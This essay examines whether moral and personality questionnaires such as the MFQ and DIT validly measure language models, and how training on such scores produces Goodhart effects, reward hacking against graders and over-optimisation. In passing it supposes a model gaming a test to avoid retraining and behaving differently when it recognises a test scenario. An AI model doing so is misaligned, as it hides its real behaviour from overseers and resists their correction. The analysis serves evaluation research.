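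Once a model can tell that an item is about kindness, it can give the answer that its training favours. Han and colleagues found that tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than base models did. A 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, which Contreras cites, found that as models saw more items, their answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. Moral tests are probably worse affected than personality tests, because the desirable answers, such as valuing compassion, are easier to recognise.

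Reply probabilities are also an imperfect measure of conduct, because they show how a model scores five replies that someone else wrote, and the model might never write any of them. Among people, value labels explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the replies' average ratings. But people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, so the weak result for models can't be entirely due to the material.

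### Evidence in favour of the scores

In people, general moral values correlate with behavior at about 0.3 at best, and some of these correlations look less weak by comparison. Contreras's average of 0.09 rises to about 0.15 after correction for unreliable measurement, roughly half the human figure.

Asking about a particular behaviour predicts what a model does better than asking about general traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards specific tasks, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a gambling game. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers. The questions and the task were in the same conversation.

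| Task | Task-specific questions | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The average for the task-specific questions was 0.40, close to the 0.47 that researchers find for intentions in people. This is the strongest evidence that a model's self-report can predict what it does. However, the average leaves out a fourth task, on implicit bias, where models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers (−0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch on this task and compare it to people who try too hard to suppress a prejudice, but it is still a failure for a developer who wants a less biased model. Including this task lowers the average to 0.25. The models also ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

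A model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between test answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Separate conversations are the relevant case for training, because users don't give the model a questionnaire before a task.

There is also some evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow. The table shows how well each model's ranking from the 40-item values questionnaire matched its reply probabilities in Song and colleagues' results.

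| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.08 | 0.52 |

The larger model did better in every family, though barely in GPT-OSS. But on the Big Five, the larger model did worse in the Gemma and GPT-OSS families. In Han and colleagues' study, 82 percent of the links for the largest Qwen model ran in the human direction, compared with 43 to 50 percent for small Llama and Qwen models. The largest Qwen model was the only one that did clearly better than chance. Contreras's sample included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap remained in early 2026.

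In a widely cited study, Serapio-García and colleagues reported good validity for questionnaire scores from the largest tuned models and found that personality prompts changed the models' writing as intended. Jung and colleagues object that the variation in that study came from personas the researchers had supplied. If a prompt tells a model to be outgoing, its questionnaire answers and its writing can both follow the prompt without showing how the model behaves by default.

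The evidence on moral tests specifically is thin and partly contradictory. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues as showing "moral hypocrisy", a gap between models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases. Jung and colleagues summarise the same study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability. None of these comparisons used the DIT. The closest evidence for that test is the disputed mismatch between models' Kohlberg stages and their choices.

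### Describing a model and changing one

Most of these studies test whether a score describes a model as it is. A developer who trains on the score needs to know whether changing it changes the model's behavior, and the answers can differ. Suppose every model strongly agrees that cheating is wrong. Their identical answers can't predict which of them will cheat, but training one of them to disagree might still make it cheat more. Conversely, self-reported verbosity correlates at least loosely with rated verbosity, but a model trained to call itself concise could still write long answers.

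Prompts that assign a persona change how models answer questionnaires, but they have mostly failed to change conduct. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and tested which measures revealed the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness revealed it clearly, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. The coefficients for sycophancy, which should rise with agreeableness, were between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed questionnaire answers but not risk-taking. Many developers would want an agreeable model that doesn't give in to users, but they couldn't have told from the agreeableness score whether they had one.

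Song and colleagues used demographic personas and compared the resulting changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They scored the match from −1 (opposite changes) to 1 (the same changes). The match averaged 0.60 across eight personas for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for reply probabilities. With a right-wing persona, questionnaire scores shifted much as they would for right-wing Europeans (0.70), while reply probabilities shifted largely the opposite way (−0.69).

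The same researchers compared four base models with their tuned versions, which bears more directly on the question about training. Tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially valued traits and values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. The tuning wasn't aimed at the questionnaires, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it were.

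Nie and colleagues trained models directly on survey ratings, and the models' verdicts on real disputes shifted as intended for several values. Changing a model's weights may therefore work where giving it a persona doesn't. Verdicts may also be easier to change than behaviour under pressure, which the sycophancy test measures.

A direct test for the MFQ would take fairly few resources. A developer could train one copy of a model to give higher authority ratings and another to keep the model's original ratings, then give both copies a set of dilemmas like Julia's. If the first copy rated authority higher but gave Julia the same advice as the second, the training would have changed its questionnaire answers without affecting its advice to her.

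## What optimization does to a test score

A model whose authority score rose while its advice to Julia stayed the same would show the Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a score and the construct it is meant to measure. A developer needs to know which one is occurring, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

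### Four ways to lose the link

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is selecting on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. When a developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest DIT score, part of its lead may come from luck or skill at ranking tasks, so the score will tend to overstate its moral reasoning. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

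In the extremal variant, optimization pushes a score beyond the range where anyone has checked what it means. Psychologists validated the MFQ on people, few of whom give every care item the top rating. A higher care score may well go with kinder advice within the ordinary range, but a model trained to the top of the scale might become so unwilling to cause distress that it advised a doctor to hide a diagnosis from a patient. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this variant is harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because behaviour can change sharply at the extremes.

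In the causal variant, someone changes the score without changing what normally produces it. A teacher who alters her students' grades does this, and so does a developer who fine-tunes a model on the DIT's answer key. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which helps students on two tests and probably weakens the correlation between them. Skill at recognising post-conventional items could likewise raise a model's scores on both the DIT and the DIT2.

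Gaming, or adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. If a government let schools use only models with a P score above 60, a company could train its model on the test items so that it passed and could be sold to schools. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A model could also game the test if it recognised the questions and gave the expected answers to avoid being retrained.

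### Selection in numbers

A small model shows how much selecting on noise can matter. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent parts, the trait that the test is meant to measure and skill at taking the test. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0. The trait has a variance of 1, and test skill has a variance of v. The expected trait of a model with score s is then:

E(trait | score = s) = s ÷ (1 + v)

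| Variance of test skill (v) | Expected trait at a score of 3 | Expected trait two standard deviations above the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

Half of a high score comes from the trait when v = 1, but only a tenth does when v = 9. The last column is a fairer comparison of the two tests, because a score of 3 is exceptional when v = 1 but ordinary when v = 9. A reliable test can still have a large v, because test skill can be as stable as the trait.

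The formula assumes that the two parts add up, that they are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer only chooses among existing models. Training violates the last assumption. If training adds 3 points to a model's test skill and nothing to the trait, the score rises by 3, whatever v was beforehand.

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected level of the trait, so selection alone gives disappointing results but not harmful ones. Other kinds of error can be worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. An error that raises every answer's score by the same amount is harmless because the measure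 still ranks the answers correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### What happens to over-optimized reward models

No published experiment appears to have tracked how a moral test loses its validity as a model trains on it. The closest evidence comes from research on reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the reward with a true score. Human ratings were too expensive to supply that score, so the paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". It trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized a GPT-3-style model against the smaller ones.

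The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the gold score closely followed this formula:

R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, so a better measure allowed more useful optimization before the decline.

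These models are now old, but the pattern has held. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that their formula for the limits of optimization fitted the results closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

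The most relevant recent experiment used checklists, which resemble a moral test's scoring key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A grading model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training.

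With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply while the stronger models' scores soon levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. On the medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of these at the start and 65 percent by the end. The grader's most common error was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer contained only one part. A grader of moral arguments could easily make the same mistake, for example by giving full credit to an answer that mentions the neighbour's rights but never explains why they outweigh loyalty to a brother.

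With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the medical figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend. But judges who saw no checklist preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. Training had made the answers more complete by the checklist's standards but less accurate, concise and relevant, and better grading can't help with qualities that the checklist leaves out.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions got worse almost immediately. The table shows its accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training, at three early checkpoints in a 476-step run.

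| Step | KL divergence | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The score fell by only 14 questions, but on a larger set of 320, the final model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were also longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

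Changing a prompt can also inflate a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 study by Wahi in which one change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23 to 80 percent. The model copied the expected vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely than before. A developer who searched for the prompt with the highest moral score could likewise raise the score without improving the model's moral judgment.

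### From reward models to a short questionnaire

The results apply fairly directly to a grader of free-text moral arguments, which is a reward model of the same general kind. Checking the grader against human scorers before training would be sensible but not sufficient. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them.

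Gao and colleagues' results carry over less well to a multiple-choice questionnaire such as the Defining Issues Test (DIT). A program applies the DIT's answer key without error, so there are no grading mistakes to exploit. The whole problem is the gap between the score and the moral maturity it is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the equivalent gap between the labels people give and what they really want. There is also no gold-standard score for moral maturity that would show when training has gone too far.

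The curve for a questionnaire may also have a different shape. A reward model can score any text, so a model can keep finding new ways to score higher. A questionnaire has a few dozen items and a maximum score, which a model can reach quickly by learning the answers. Training might then stop before the model's other behaviour got much worse, but there might also be no early period in which that behaviour improved. This is a guess, since nobody has measured this curve.

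### Items and answer keys in the training data

A model may have learned the test before optimization begins. The MFQ's items and scoring rules are on public websites and in academic papers, which are probably in many models' training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for knowledge of four questionnaires. The table gives their results for the MFQ. Except in the first two rows, the comparison figures are what random guessing would produce.

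| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.30 for a general description of the foundation |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 35% | 81% | 25% for a low-scoring model |
| Name the foundation an item measures (F1) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| State the points for each answer (average error) | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
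| Choose the answer that earns a requested score (average error) | 0.68 | 0.39 | 2.17 |

The evidence that models have memorised the MFQ's wording is weaker than the paper suggests. The average model's attempts to reproduce an item resembled the original less than a general description of the foundation did. Naming an item's foundation also requires no memory of the test, because any reader can tell that an item about compassion concerns care. GPT-5's success at filling in missing keywords is harder to explain without exposure to the items.

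For training, it hardly matters how a model learned about the test. A model that can tell what each item measures and how each answer is scored already has most of what it needs to produce a target score. Han and colleagues' models produced particular scores because the researchers asked them to, and rewarding those scores in training would push models to produce them without being asked.

Studies of other tests disagree about how much memorised items inflate scores. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models that could complete more riddles word for word also solved more of them, with a correlation of 0.88 across nine models. But more capable models may be better at both. *Plausible but Not Valid* checked 37 models' memory of Lithuanian psychological tests and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between recall and how well the models simulated survey respondents. The models rarely recalled an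 item, but they could still have seen the English versions.

Han and colleagues did not test the DIT, but GPT-4 scored similarly on published and new dilemmas, which suggests that memorising items had little effect on its DIT scores. Heinz's dilemma may be an exception, because textbooks often give a sample argument about it for every stage.

### How each kind of target fails

When the target is the maximum score, training rewards raising every score as far as possible. On the MFQ, a model can earn 30 out of 30 on all five foundations by giving every item the highest rating, which requires no moral priorities. On the DIT, the maximum is far above the scores of the people whose results were used to establish what the scale means. Maximum targets therefore combine selection on noise with the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

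A point target avoids extremes if the developer sets it within the human range, but many different sets of answers hit the same point. Six ratings from 0 to 5 can add up to 18 in 3,431 ways, and all of them get the same reward if the care target is 18. One of these is to answer 3 every time, and a flat respondent of this kind was as close to the Norwegian average as a steered model. A developer can rule out flat answers by setting a target for every item, but a model can then memorise the thirty targets.

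Training a model to match the distribution of human answers keeps it from always giving the same answer or always choosing extremes, unless people answer that way too. But it encourages fitting each item separately, which loses the correlations between people's answers to different items. Even a model trained to match whole questionnaires could learn only how Norwegians answer surveys, without changing the advice it gives them.

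### New items and a second test

The obvious remedy for memorisation is to change the wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests six models on public exam questions, including some about moral scenarios. Each question appears in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version that refers to the subject indirectly. A drop in accuracy suggests that a model had relied on familiar wording. A developer applying this design to the MFQ, which has no correct answers, would look for a change in the model's profile instead. But such a change would be ambiguous, because the new wording might have altered an item's meaning. The DIT's fragments are especially hard to reword because the test relies partly on their being cryptic.

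Developers can also vary the items during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a version of this on checklist rewards by leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best and raised the scores a stronger judge gave on new kinds of questions. The benefit would probably be smaller on a fixed questionnaire, because a model would still see all thirty items many times.

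Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating new scenarios continually, so that models have no fixed checklist to memorise. Researchers would then have to show that each new batch measures the same construct as the original tests, which psychologists took years to validate. Renewing the scenarios may also help only up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

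Testing a model on new questionnaire items can't show whether training changed anything beyond its questionnaire answers. Nie and colleagues' conformity training, for instance, carried over to new statements but not to verdicts on disputes.

A second test kept out of training is a stricter check if it doesn't reward the same test-taking skill. Suppose training adds 2 points to a model's score through test-taking skill and nothing through moral reasoning, and half of that new skill also helps on the second test. The second score rises by 1 point, which could be mistaken for a modest improvement in moral reasoning. A test in a different format would depend less on this skill. But if the two tests also measured different constructs, as the DIT and MFQ do, an unchanged score on the second wouldn't show that training had failed.

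### Checking behaviour

A developer can avoid much of this by looking at what the model does. After comparing 25 models, Contreras concludes that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should rest on rated samples of its behaviour, not on its self-descriptions. For a moral test, this means collecting advice the model gives before and after training and having people rate it without knowing which advice came from the trained model.

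Replacing human raters with another language model would save money but add a new measure to exploit. In Contreras's data, model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A trained model could therefore lower a model judge's verbosity rating just by writing less.

Behavioural checks are the best remedy for the causal variant because they don't depend on the questionnaire, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include. A model that gives better advice on family disputes may be no better at handling a confidential email, and a model that recognises a test scenario may behave differently in real use. Raters also have to agree on what good advice looks like, which brings back the moral disagreements that using a questionnaire seemed to avoid.

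### Limiting the optimization

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is based on KL divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as the most popular choice as of 2026:

reward used in training = test score − λ × KL divergence

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from the original, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A small drift isn't necessarily safe, since the legal model's accuracy fell while its KL divergence was still below 0.01.

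*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty for drift can fail completely when a few answers earn enormous undeserved rewards. A model can give such answers so rarely that it hardly drifts, yet its average reward becomes arbitrarily high while its real quality stays the same. This can't happen with the DIT or the MFQ, because their scores have a maximum, but a model can still reach that maximum by rote.

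For a questionnaire, the penalty may even favour rote learning. If the original model gives an item the desired rating one time in six, training it to give that rating every time adds a KL divergence of ln 6, or about 1.8, on that item and need not change any other answer. A model whose moral outlook had really changed would also answer many other questions differently. If the developer measured drift on those questions too, each change would add to the penalty, including those the developer wanted.

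It is hard to know when to stop training from the training reward alone. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker grader, performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward was still rising. The researchers found a signal that takes less computation than a panel of strong judges. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the strong judges.

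A developer could try the same thing with a description of post-conventional reasoning in place of the checklist. The signal would show when the model had stopped learning from the description, but not whether the description was a good account of moral maturity. If a model learns only the answer key, no stopping point in training is a good one.

### Several tests at once

Using several tests makes it harder to raise the reward through the quirks of any one test. In the numerical example with v = 9, averaging nine tests with independent test skills would cut v to 1 and raise the expected trait at a score of 3 from 0.3 to 1.5. If the same skill helped equally on all nine tests, v would stay at 9 after averaging.

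Experiments with groups of reward models show both effects. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a cautious way to combine the models' scores, which is to use the lowest one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier results in which cautious combinations substantially reduced over-optimization, especially when the training labels were noisy. Groups whose members were pretrained separately held up better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some failures remained because every member shared them.

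Moral questionnaires probably share weaknesses too, such as fixed answer options and desirable answers that are easy to recognise. The tests can also conflict. People with high P scores tend to support law and order less, so rewarding a model for its P score and for its MFQ authority score could push it in opposite directions. Averaging the scores would not settle how much weight each should get, so the developer would have to decide.

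### Keeping the score as a monitor

Developers can also leave the test out of training, so that the score keeps whatever validity it had, and use the test only to watch for changes. A sudden rise in a model's authority score after an update would then be a reason to examine its advice. This is probably the most sensible use of the DIT and the MFQ, because it needs only a weak link between score and behaviour.

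The protection lasts only if nobody acts on the score too often. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and always releases the one with the best score. With v = 9, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but its trait will be only about 0.5 above. Publishing the score can have the same effect, since companies may start competing on it. Monitoring also can't fix an uninformative test. If a model's MFQ answers had little to do with its advice, the advice could get much worse without any change in the score.
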